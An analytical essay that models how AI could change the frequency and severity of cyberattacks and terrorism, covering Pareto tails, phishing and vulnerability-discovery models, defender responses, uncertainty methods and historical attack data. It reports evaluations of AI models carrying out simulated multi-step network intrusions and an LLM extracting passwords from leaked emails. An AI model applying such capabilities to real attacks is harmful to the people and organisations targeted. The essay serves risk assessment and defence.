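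The simulated 32-step network attack mentioned earlier, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some sign of compounding. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while an early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, 38% more, and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, the later models GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole simulation. However, the network has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms.

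### Planning time and the tail exponent

Better odds of success can also make the tail heavier by giving attackers more time to plan. Clauset and colleagues propose a model of terrorism in which longer planning allows a more harmful attack but gives the state more chances to stop the plot and the plotters more chances to abandon it. They assume that as planning time increases, potential severity grows exponentially and the chance of carrying out the attack falls exponentially.

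Call the growth rate g and the failure rate f. After t months, a plan could do harm of m × e^(gt), and a share e^(-ft) of plans have survived. Suppose also that equally many attackers aim for each length of planning. Among the attacks that go ahead, the share with more than t months of planning is then e^(-ft) as well. Harm greater than x requires more than ln(x/m)/g months, so

P(severity > x) = e^(-f × ln(x/m)/g) = (x/m)^(-f/g)

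This is a Pareto distribution whose tail exponent is the failure rate divided by the growth rate:

a = f/g

A failure rate of 0.3 a month and a growth rate of 0.2 a month give the running example's exponent of 1.5. A $100 million attack takes 23 months to plan, and one plan in 1,000 survives that long. If AI helped attackers avoid detection and cut the failure rate by 25%, to 0.225, the exponent would fall to 1.125 and 5.6 plans in 1,000 would survive. Raising the growth rate by a third instead would also lower the exponent to 1.125.

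The lower failure rate also lets more plans of every length go ahead, so it raises attack frequency as well as severity. If attackers' intentions don't change, the number of attacks carried out is proportional to 1/f, so it rises from 2 a year to 2.67. The expected annual loss becomes 2.67 × $9 million = $24 million, compared with $18 million from the heavier tail alone.

If AI made attackers plan twice as fast and defenders catch them twice as fast, the exponent would stay at 1.5. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds something similar in a model of layered computer defenses. Speeding up attack and defense equally doesn't change each attempt's chance of success, but it lets attackers make more attempts per year.

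Clauset and colleagues print the planning model's ratio the other way round. They give the density exponent as 1 − κ/λ, where κ is the growth rate and λ is a negative number that represents failures, so the tail exponent is the growth rate divided by the failure rate. Under this formula, cutting the failure rate by 25% would raise the tail exponent from 1.5 to 2 and make catastrophes rarer, which contradicts the assumptions they state in words.

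The error appears to come from swapping two exponentials. The review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the general rule that if y has a density proportional to e^(uy), and x is proportional to e^(vy), then x has a density exponent of 1 − u/v. Here y is planning time, u is −f and v is g, which gives 1 + f/g. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, by Clauset and Young, has an earlier version of the model that already put the growing exponential in the place of u and the shrinking one in the place of v. *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* (Reed and Hughes, 2002), which Clauset and colleagues adapted, has the correct ratio. It shows that anything that grows exponentially until a random stopping time has a power-law tail, with an exponent equal to the stopping rate divided by the growth rate.

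Clauset and colleagues describe their model as a toy model, and they expect the choice of weapon, target or resources to limit how severe an attack can become. Their evidence for the model is mostly anecdotal. Planning for the attacks of September 11, 2001 is thought to have begun in 1996, while the hastily organized attack on the London Underground on July 21, 2005 failed when none of the main charges exploded.

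*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) offers a rival to the planning model. It analyzes a population of terrorist cells that merge with one another and occasionally break up into individuals. If harm is proportional to the size of the cell, the tail exponent is 1.5, regardless of how the cells break up. That is close to the exponent in terrorism records, so the records give little reason to prefer one model over the other. But the models have different implications for policy and for AI. Helping cells survive would make the tail heavier in the planning model but would not change the tail exponent in this one.

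AI could still change the merging model's results by changing how much harm each cell can do. If AI made every member three times as destructive, the scale of the severity distribution would triple. If larger cells gained proportionally more than small ones, so that harm grew as cell size to the power 4/3, the exponent would fall to 1.5/(4/3) = 1.125.

### Cheaper attempts and smaller victims

So far the attackers have chosen the same victims as before. But many possible attacks never happen because they would lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that an attacker could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

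Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the attacker's calculation into a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding and exploiting the weakness

They compare software with 10,000 users to software with 10 million. Attacking the smaller product is cheaper, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so profit-seeking attackers mostly leave it alone. AI that cuts the fixed cost makes the smaller product worth attacking. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) shows that a large initial cost also leads attackers to put off developing new attacks, so lowering that cost could bring those attacks forward.

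In the running example, suppose attackers receive a tenth of what the victim loses and succeed in 1% of attempts. An attempt on a victim who would lose $3 million then brings in an average of $3,000, and an attempt on one who would lose $200,000 brings in $200. If each attempt costs $1,000, only the larger victims are worth attacking. If AI lowers the cost to $100, the smaller ones are worth attacking too. Attackers might then continue their 200 attempts a year on large victims and add 800 on small ones, resulting in eight more successes a year.

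| | Attacks a year | Mean severity | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger victims | 2 | $3 million | $6 million |
| Smaller victims | 8 | $0.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Together | 10 | $0.76 million | $7.6 million |

Attacks become five times as frequent, mean severity falls by 75%, and the expected annual loss rises by 27%. If none of the new attacks can grow very large, the frequency of $100 million losses stays at 0.002 a year. An analyst who multiplied the old curve by five would predict an expected annual loss of $30 million and five times as many $100 million losses. An analyst who looked only at the average loss per attack would conclude that attacks had become milder, and one who recorded only losses of $1 million or more might see no change.

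Lower costs can also raise severity. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that need separate work on each victim. Attackers who do this separate work reach far fewer people, so they have to pick unusually valuable ones. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken this trade-off by doing the work cheaply, for example by tailoring an extortion demand to each victim's stolen files. Each successful attack would then bring in more money, probably by doing more harm.

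Carlini and colleagues tested part of this idea on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as standard software, but processing the emails cost $60 to $100 instead of $1.50. The higher cost would deter attackers only while it exceeded the value of the extra passwords, and the researchers expected prices to keep falling. Their argument applies to criminals who want money. If attempts become cheaper, a group that wants to kill as many people as possible still has no reason to turn to smaller targets.

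### Defenders who adapt

An uplift measured against today's defenses may not last. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, work through several examples for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. One concerns phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to people in an organization. The campaign succeeds if at least one person clicks and nobody raises the alarm. For N messages, each with a chance c of a click, h of a report by its recipient and d of detection by software,

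chance of undetected success = (1 − (1 − c)^N) × ((1 − h) × (1 − d))^N

More messages make a click more likely but also give defenders more chances to notice, so each scenario has a best number to send.

| Scenario | Click | Human report | Software detection | Best number of messages | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes the messages | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
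| Detection improves too | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

AI makes each message ten times as likely to get a click, but the campaign only three times as likely to succeed. Better detection then cancels that gain, although Lohn and Jackson say that their 25% detection rate may be optimistic. But attackers now need only 2 messages per organization instead of 26. If the supply of good messages had been their only limit, they could run 13 times as many campaigns at the original success rate. Lohn and Jackson warn that organizations once too obscure to attract targeted attacks might start to receive them.

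Their model of software flaws shows how an uplift can change with time. The rate at which a searcher finds new flaws after t weeks is

R = C × t^-α

where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly new finds dry up. For people who report flaws in return for rewards, Lohn and Jackson estimate that C is about 6 a week and α about 0.4. They compare these people with an AI that searches ten times as fast and with a more creative AI whose α is ten times smaller. Adding up the weekly rates, and treating each week of the fast AI's work as ten weeks of human searching, gives these approximate totals:

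| Searcher | Flaws found in 1 year | Flaws found in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| People | 110 | 430 |
| Ten times as fast | 430 | 1,700 |
| More creative | 280 | 2,500 |

The fast AI searches at ten times the speed but finds only four times as many flaws, because it reaches the difficult ones sooner. The creative AI is behind after a year but well ahead after ten, so a test lasting a few weeks would wrongly predict which one finds more in the long run. Who benefits also depends on who searches first. If α is above 1, a tool eventually finds almost no new flaws, so a developer could remove most of those it can find before releasing the software. A creative tool keeps finding more, and attackers can use whatever defenders have not yet fixed.

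Once a flaw is public, attackers who can exploit it sooner may be able to do more damage in a single attack. Lohn and Jackson model a race between attackers writing code to exploit the flaw and defenders installing the fix. With their baseline figures, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and falls to 8.5% after a year. An attacker with working code on the first day would find nearly every affected system unprotected, so a single mass attack could reach more victims. Installing fixes faster would reduce the number of systems exposed, and in their model it helps much more than writing fixes faster. These figures cover only the 22% of flaws that become public before a fix exists.

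Defenders can also add layers of defense. In Lohn's newer model, an attacker has to get past n defenses, each of which fails with probability p, so an attempt succeeds with probability p^n. Ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time let through about one attempt in 4,600. Three more of these defenses would offset a twelvefold increase in attempts. Compounding can also help attackers. If AI raised each defense's failure rate from 43% to 60%, attempts against ten defenses would succeed 28 times as often.

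This arrangement protects much less against attackers who learn. If a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the number of tries needed grows only in proportion to the number of defenses. With 15 defenses that each fail one time in 20, an attacker needs an average of 285 failed tries to break them all, and defenders must rely on noticing one of those tries. Lohn calculates that if they notice 5% of them, 100,000 attackers have less than a 5% chance of any undetected breach. But this calculation uses the average for every attacker. Some will need far fewer tries, and allowing for that variation raises the chance to about 99%. Bringing it back below 5% would take 22 defenses. Lohn's broader point still holds, since seven extra defenses are few compared with 100,000 attackers, but the safety margin is much smaller than the average suggests.

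Active defenders had large effects in experiments. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) let AI agents attack simulated networks, then added AI agents to defend them. Attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% on undefended networks and from 0% to 55% on defended ones, although the two ranges do not cover exactly the same networks. On one company network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% without stopping the attack. Counting any intrusion as a success for the attacker would show no benefit there, because the defender reduced only the attack's severity.

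### Feedback and the case against multiplying factors

A higher success rate makes attacks more profitable, which draws in new attackers. A rise in successful attacks also gives defenders a reason to spend more. A small model can include both responses. Suppose AI would raise the success rate from 1% to 3% if nobody reacted. Attackers increase their attempts in proportion to the square root of the success rate. Defenders respond to losses, and their response halves the success rate for each fourfold rise in successful attacks.

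| Who responds | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Attackers | 346 | 3% | 10.4 |
| Defenders | 200 | 2.1% | 4.2 |
| Both | 274 | 1.9% | 5.1 |

The strength of each response is invented, but the table shows how an uplift can move between categories. When both sides respond, the attack frequency is close to the simple estimate of 6, but the success rate rises 1.9-fold instead of threefold, and attempts rise by 37% even though AI did not directly make them easier. If only one side responds, the simple estimate is too low by 42% or too high by 44%, depending on which side it is.

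The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger raised this problem with SaferAI, whose method multiplies separately estimated factors. Roger expected the number of attacks to rise sharply if they became very profitable, but also expected further attacks to bring diminishing returns as defenders reacted and the easiest victims ran out. A model that leaves out such effects could be badly wrong even if every factor were well estimated. Roger would rather show cybersecurity experts what an AI system can do and ask them directly how much damage to expect, with their reasoning written down.

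SaferAI's modelers agreed that these effects exist and that the biggest drawback of their models for now was probably that they were static. For example, the models use a single number of attacks per actor, which doesn't capture how an actor's behavior might change after the first attack. The modelers could link the factors with copulas, functions that describe how variables move together. But experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. The modelers also doubted that asking experts directly for a single total would solve the problem, because experts had told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and people asked for a total might be imagining different attacks. Estimating the factors separately also shows where the risk comes from, which helps in deciding what to defend.

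Roger answered that agreement on narrow questions is a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every factor but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and a formula chosen by the organizers hides that disagreement. The modelers replied that experts could disagree partly because they picture different scenarios. They hope to collect estimates of both the factors and the total, and use the totals to check the model built from factors.

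Neither side had tested which method predicts better. But leaving the links out is still an estimate, because multiplying the factors as if they were independent sets the strength of every response to zero. An analyst with no data on those responses can still try several strengths, as in the table, and report how much the result changes.

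## Theory: what happens when the size of the uplift is uncertain

So far each uplift has had a known size. In practice, an analyst might think that AI triples the attack frequency but accept that it could have no effect or multiply the frequency by nine. The fall in the tail exponent might be just as uncertain. Each possible value gives a different curve, and together they form the kind of family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick proposed.

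Earthquake engineers routinely build such families. *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes how they arrange competing models as the branches of a "logic tree". They weight each branch by how strongly they believe in it and calculate one hazard curve per branch. Three branches are enough to show how uncertainty about frequency differs from uncertainty about the tail.

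### A constant band and a widening band

Suppose AI multiplies the attack frequency in the running example by 1, 3 or 9, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Successful attacks then happen 2, 6 or 18 times a year, and severity doesn't change. The highest curve is nine times the lowest at every level of loss, and the three curves are parallel on logarithmic axes. At every level of loss, the probability-weighted average is four times the baseline, and the ninefold case accounts for 56% of that average.

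Now suppose that attackers succeed twice a year in every case, but the tail exponent could be 1.5, 1.25 or 1.1, with the same probabilities. At $100 million the three frequencies are 0.002, 0.0063 and 0.0126 a year, and their weighted average is

1/4 × 0.002 + 1/2 × 0.0063 + 1/4 × 0.0126 = 0.0068 attacks a year.

The last term is 46% of the total, although the analyst gives the heaviest tail only a 25% chance of being right.

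| Loss of at least | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.25 | Exponent 1.1 | Highest ÷ lowest | Average | Share from exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| $100 million | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0126 | 6.3 | 0.0068 | 46% |
| $10 billion | 0.000002 | 0.00002 | 0.00008 | 40 | 0.00003 | 65% |
| $1 trillion | 0.000000002 | 0.000000063 | 0.0000005 | 250 | 0.00000016 | 80% |

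The band widens because the ratio between the outer curves is (x/m)^(1.5 − 1.1), which grows with the loss. Everyone in this example agrees about how often attackers succeed, but their estimates for $1 trillion attacks still differ by a factor of 250.

Uncertainty about the severity scale gives a constant band, because a change of scale has the same effect on a Pareto tail as a change of frequency. Real hazard studies can also show a roughly constant band. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) compared 30 studies of sites such as nuclear power plants. The uncertainty was about the same for shaking expected once in 475 years and once in 100,000 years, although Aldama-Bustos and Douglas had expected it to vary with the rarity of the shaking. Those results depend on which models the engineers included, so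 they are weak grounds for assuming a constant band for AI-assisted attacks.

### The average curve and the median curve

An analyst can summarize a family in one curve by taking the average or the median frequency at each level of loss. In the second example, the median is always the curve with an exponent of 1.25. The average is 8% above the median at $100 million, 52% above at $10 billion, and 2.5 times as high at $1 trillion.

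The average curve bends toward the heaviest tail in the family as losses grow, so no single Pareto exponent reproduces it. An analyst who averaged the exponents first would get 1.275 and put the frequency of $1 trillion attacks at less than a third of the true average.

Two assessments from around 1990 show how much the choice can matter. The Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. According to Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, their median curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's averages were much higher because its range of uncertainty was wider.

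*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that anyone who needs a single curve for a decision should always use the average. This fits cost-benefit analysis, since the expected benefit of preventing an attack depends on its average frequency. Also, the average frequency of ransomware attacks plus the average frequency of other attacks equals the average frequency of all attacks, which is not generally true of medians.

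Finland's nuclear regulator instead bases plant design on the shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years on the median curve. Mäntyniemi and colleagues observe that this practice is long established in Finland and would be hard to change. A similar rule for AI might allow one $10 billion attack every 50,000 years. The second example would pass on the median curve, which is exactly at that limit, but fail on the average curve, which gives one attack every 33,000 years.

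The median is the right curve for reporting a central opinion, a value as likely to be too low as too high. It also changes less when someone revises a probability that nobody can defend precisely. If the analyst lowered the probability of the 1.1 exponent from 1/4 to 1/8 and moved the difference to 1.25, the average frequency of $1 trillion attacks would fall by 35% and the median would stay the same. But that stability makes the median a poor guide to catastrophes, because even a 49% chance of a much heavier tail can leave it unchanged.

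The average can be extreme in the other direction. Suppose the analyst moves 5% of the probability from an exponent of 1.1 to one of 0.9. The average frequency of $1 trillion attacks more than triples, to 0.00000053 a year. This is higher than the frequency for an exponent of 1.1, even though the analyst is 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher than that. This average is still the right input to an expected-cost calculation, but readers need to know that three-quarters of it comes from a 5% possibility.

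To estimate the chance of at least one attack over several years, the analyst should average the probabilities, not the frequencies. In the first example, the average frequency of attacks above $10 million is 0.25 a year, which would imply a 92% chance of at least one in ten years. The three cases give chances of 47%, 85% and 99.7%, and their weighted average is 79%. The results differ because the unknown multiplier is the same every year, so a high or low attack frequency lasts the whole decade. The two methods nearly agree for rare attacks. For attacks above $100 million, averaging the frequencies gives 7.7% and averaging the probabilities gives 7.5%.

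### Medians don't multiply

Estimates of uplift are usually skewed, because a multiplier can't fall below zero but can be very large. A multiplier with a 25% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 3 and a 25% chance of being 9 has a median of 3 and an average of 4. The product of three independent multipliers like this has a median of 27 and an average of 64.

If the logarithm of a multiplier has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its average is e^(σ²/2) times its median. A steep severity curve enlarges the gap. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas use a formula that links the average-to-median ratio to both σ and the slope of the hazard curve. Rewritten for the frequency of large losses when the severity scale is uncertain, it is

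average frequency / median frequency = e^(a²σ²/2)

With σ = 0.7, the analyst is 90% confident that the scale is between about a third and three times its median. The average scale is 1.28 times the median, but with an exponent of 1.5, the average frequency of large losses is 1.7 times its median.

The product of the medians can also differ from the median of the product. Suppose AI has a 40% chance of quadrupling the number of attempts and otherwise leaves it unchanged, and the same is independently true of the success rate. Each multiplier has a median of 1, so multiplying the medians gives 1, or no uplift. But the median of the product is 4, because there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two quadruples.

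| Change in attack frequency | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 4 times | 48% |
| 16 times | 16% |

The median uplift is fourfold and the average is 4.84-fold. An expert panel could correctly judge that each factor would probably stay the same, but a modeler who multiplied those most likely values would predict no uplift and miss a 64% chance that attacks become at least four times as frequent.

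### When one AI model raises everything together

A highly capable AI model might bring in more attackers, raise their success rate and increase the harm each success does, while a weak one might do none of these. Suppose the multipliers for attempts, success rate and severity are each 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the simulation draws them independently, a high multiplier for attempts can come with low ones for the other two. If all three depend on the model's capability, they rise together.

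| | Drawn independently | Rising together |
|---|---|---|
| Median expected annual loss | $48 million | $48 million |
| Average expected annual loss | $68 million | $122 million |
| Chance of a 64-fold uplift | 1.6% | 25% |
| Chance of no uplift | 1.6% | 25% |
| Average attacks over $100 million, a year | 0.037 | 0.076 |

The expert estimates and the median loss are the same in both columns, but independent draws cut the average loss almost in half and make both extremes look unlikely. Independent draws can instead overstate the expected loss if AI mostly leads attackers to pursue smaller victims, because attempts then rise as average severity falls.

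Murray and colleagues preserve part of this correlation by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing and another thinks it quadruples both attempts and the success rate. Drawing by expert gives multipliers of 1 or 16, with an average of 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each factor gives an average of 6.25 and creates combinations that neither expert believes.

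Their experts also estimate each factor for an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. Fixing the model's ability removes the largest common cause, but the experts may still be wrong about several factors for the same reason. For example, if success on the benchmark is a poor guide to real attacks, all the uplift estimates will be too high. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the covariance between the number of actors and the probability of success. They suggest adding a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a parent of the factors it affects.

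A single correlation coefficient may not capture how the factors are linked. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, discusses variables that are linked mainly at their extremes. In a severe hurricane, for example, wind, flooding and storm surge can all cause damage at once, and ignoring such links can lead to underestimates of catastrophic losses. If only the most capable AI models raise all three factors, a correlation estimated from weaker models would miss that link and could also lead to underestimates.

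### Weitzman's argument about an unknown spread

Choosing three possible exponents does not settle how small the exponent could be, and an argument from climate economics implies that a limited record can never fully settle it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that uncertainty about a distribution's spread can give predictions a heavy tail, even if the distribution itself has a thin one.

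Suppose an outcome y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation s. Weitzman calls s a scale parameter, but it measures the spread of y and is not the smallest loss m. The analyst has n observations and starts with a prior probability density for s proportional to s^-k, which makes large values of s unlikely without ruling them out. Averaging the normal curve over every remaining value of s gives a prediction with density proportional to

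(1 + (y − μ)²/(n × v))^(-(n + k)/2)

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This is a Student-t distribution. Far from the mean it falls like a power law with a tail exponent of n + k − 1, while a normal curve falls much faster.

With ten observations and the standard choice of k = 1, the chance of a result more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If the analyst knew the standard deviation exactly, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. More data makes the tail thinner, but it stays fatter than a normal tail for any finite number of observations.

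In Weitzman's climate model, y is the logarithm of future consumption, so consumption falls exponentially as y falls. People value an extra unit of consumption more as they become poorer. In the far tail, that value grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. Weitzman then set a lower bound on consumption, based on what a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. The "dismal theorem" is that the expected value grows without limit as that amount rises.

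The argument applies directly to the tail exponent. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, ln(x/m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so 1/a is a scale parameter in Weitzman's sense. Suppose n past attacks give an estimated exponent of a₀, and the analyst uses the standard prior, proportional to 1/a. Averaging over the exponents that remain possible gives

P(severity > x) = (1 + a₀ × ln(x/m)/n)^-n

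As n grows, this approaches the ordinary Pareto formula. With two attacks a year and an estimated exponent of 1.5, the predicted frequencies are:

| Loss of at least | Exponent known exactly | Estimated from 100 attacks | Estimated from 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.0105 |
| $10 billion | 0.000002 | 0.0000048 | 0.00034 |
| $1 trillion | 0.000000002 | 0.000000013 | 0.000027 |

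With ten past attacks, a $10 billion loss is 170 times as likely as the best estimate of the exponent implies. With 100 attacks, the probability that the true exponent is 1 or less is only about 1 in 12,000, but that is enough to make the expected loss infinite. These figures assume that past attacks are evidence about future ones. If AI has changed the exponent, only attacks since the change count toward the sample size, n.

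### The reply: limits on harm and better priors

The economist William Nordhaus gave the main reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He argued that the dismal theorem depends on two strong assumptions: that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, and that the uncertain parameter has no upper limit. Under the first assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, but real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* likewise finds that a limit on the value of extra consumption makes the expectation finite even with a fat tail. With such a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

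Nordhaus also objected to the prior, because scientists rarely start from near-total ignorance and learn only from a sample. They also have theory and other kinds of evidence. Nordhaus, for example, used ice-core records to argue that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 12°C of warming.

To find out how much the tail matters, Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with ever rarer events included. A building code might set a safe distance from a fault by considering earthquakes expected once in 100 years, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000. If the distance converges, the tail may be important, but the analysis still has an answer. If it never converges, Nordhaus calls the problem "strong tail dominance". The same test works for expected annual loss if the model caps losses, counts anything larger as equal to the cap, and is rerun with ever higher caps.

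| Largest possible loss | Exponent of 1.5, 1.25 or 1.1 | Estimated from 100 attacks | Estimated from 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $8.8 million | $6.1 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $10.6 million | $6.4 million | $65 million |
| No limit | $12 million | Infinite | Infinite |

With 100 past attacks, Nordhaus's reply succeeds. Larger losses begin to add more to the expected loss than smaller ones only above about $300 billion billion, which is far more than the world is worth, so any realistic limit on losses gives nearly the same expected loss. With ten past attacks, larger losses begin to add more at $28 million, and the expected loss depends mainly on the limit.

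Weitzman had anticipated the objection. A limit makes the result finite, but the result may depend heavily on a limit nobody understands. A prior that rules out large values more firmly has the same problem. The climate studies that Conte and Kelly review differ on how much the limit matters. In one, the amount worth paying to avoid all damage stayed between 3% and 5% of consumption as the limit on warming rose from 20°C to 50°C. In another, where the limit was a floor on consumption, lowering the floor from 0.5% of today's level to a ten-millionth of it raised the amount worth paying from 10% of consumption a year to 99%.

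Weitzman made an exception for risks whose total damage is clearly limited, such as those that affect only a small part of a person's or a society's wealth. A cyberattack on one company is such a risk, but a deliberately caused epidemic fits the exception much less well. The limit may also affect the decision less than it affects the estimate. If a safeguard is worth its cost with a limit of $1 billion, raising the limit to $1 trillion strengthens the case for it.

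### How a bounded distribution removes the tail

An analyst can also settle the matter by accident, when turning experts' answers into probability distributions. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies in the range. They then fit a bounded distribution to every quantity. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. For quantities with no natural limits, such as money, they use a version called PERT, whose mean is

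(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value)/6

One reason for choosing bounded distributions was to rule out impossible estimates. That makes sense for a success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Harm per attack has a limit too, but the upper limit of the PERT distribution comes from fitting a curve to the expert's range, not from facts about how much an attack could destroy.

Suppose an analyst used PERT for the losses from individual attacks in the running example, with $1 million as both the smallest and the most likely loss, and 5% of attacks costing more than $7.4 million, as in the original Pareto distribution. The fitted maximum is then $15 million, so the PERT model excludes any larger loss. In the Pareto model, attacks above $15 million happen about once every 29 years and account for a quarter of the expected annual loss. The PERT fit might still look cautious, because its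 mean severity is $3.4 million, slightly higher than the Pareto mean of $3 million.

Murray and colleagues' distributions describe averages, not individual attacks, so a bound in their method limits how wrong the best guess can be. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the tail exponent is between 1.1 and 1.5, but hasn't said where outside that range the other 10% lies. A bounded fit might stop at 1.05, while an unbounded one would leave some chance of 0.9. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of 0.9 more than tripled the average frequency of $1 trillion attacks, so the shape of the fitted curve could affect the result more than anything the expert said.

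Murray and colleagues list a simulation with two loops as a possible extension, but don't use it. The outer loop draws a set of parameters, and the inner loop draws individual outcomes given those parameters. This would produce a full family of curves. But if the inner loop drew losses from the PERT distribution above, it would never produce a $100 million attack. An analyst can check for this by fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the same answers, with an explicit limit on total harm, and comparing how often $100 million attacks occur under each fit.

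## Historical data: how heavy the severity tail is and whether a change would show

Tail exponents in records of terrorist attacks are close to the running example's 1.5. Estimates for cyber losses are mostly lower, and some are low enough to make the mean infinite. Nearly all of these attacks happened before capable AI existed, so the records are evidence about the baseline. They also indicate roughly how many attacks it would take to detect a change from that baseline due to AI.

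### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset and colleagues used a database of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006, in which 10,878 attacks killed or injured at least one person. They report density exponents, so the table subtracts 1 from each. The first row counts deaths only, and the others combine deaths and injuries.

| Attacks | Number on record | Number in the fitted tail | Tail exponent | Standard error |
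|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deadly attacks | 9,101 | 547 | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| In OECD countries | 1,244 | 158 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| In other countries | 9,634 | 438 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 412 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 744 | 1.37 | 0.05 |
| Fire | 133 | 85 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With an exponent of 1.38, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 24 times as common as attacks that kill at least 1,000. Attacks are rarer in the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrialized countries, but the tail is heavier there, so a larger share of them do great harm. Industrial technology might explain this, or attackers might save their most ambitious plans for those countries for political reasons. Clauset and colleagues give some weight to politics, because eight of the 30 countries account for 84% of the OECD attacks.

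The exponent of 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons is the lowest in the table and the least reliable. The 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, and Clauset and colleagues warn that the Tokyo figure is too high. Cutting it tenfold would lower the mean from 274 casualties to 37, but it would raise the exponent only to about 0.54, because the estimate uses the logarithm of each casualty count. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the other 18 attacks averaged 11 casualties and the record therefore contains almost no information about large chemical or biological attacks.

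### What predicts the number of attacks and what predicts their size

Clauset and colleagues also tested whether the conditions that make attacks more common make them deadlier. They started from a model by the political scientist Quan Li, which predicts how many attacks a country suffers in a year from its income, inequality, political institutions, past attacks and other variables. It gave similar results on their own database. They then used the same variables to predict the number of deaths in each deadly attack. Almost none had a detectable effect, and only a variable for armed conflict had a coefficient more than two standard errors from zero. Past attacks were the strongest predictor of further attacks but had no clear relation to how many people each attack killed.

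They add that the model never predicted ten or more deaths from an attack, while the attack on New York in 2001 killed 2,749 people. That comparison shows less than it seems to, because a regression predicts averages and the average deadly attack killed about four people. Heavy tails also make averages noisy, so the regression could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that whatever raises attack frequency also raises severity. It is weak evidence about AI, because none of Li's variables measures attackers' skill or technology.

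The clearest sign of a change over time is in attacks with explosives. Clauset and colleagues divided these attacks into four decades and estimated the number of casualties at which the power law begins in each. It was between 2 and 20 in the first three decades and 49 in the decade from 1998. They suggest that better explosives may be the cause, but leave testing this to later research. Suicide bombings don't explain the change, although they caused an average of 41 casualties and other attacks with explosives caused 14. The addition of more domestic attacks to the database in 1998 explains only part of it.

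A later start to the power law means that the pattern among small and medium-sized attacks changed. The exponent need not have fallen, and Clauset and colleagues don't give exponents for the separate decades. In the planning-time model, weapons that made harm grow faster with planning would lower the exponent, and this record neither supports nor rules out such an effect.

### The chance of an attack as deadly as September 11

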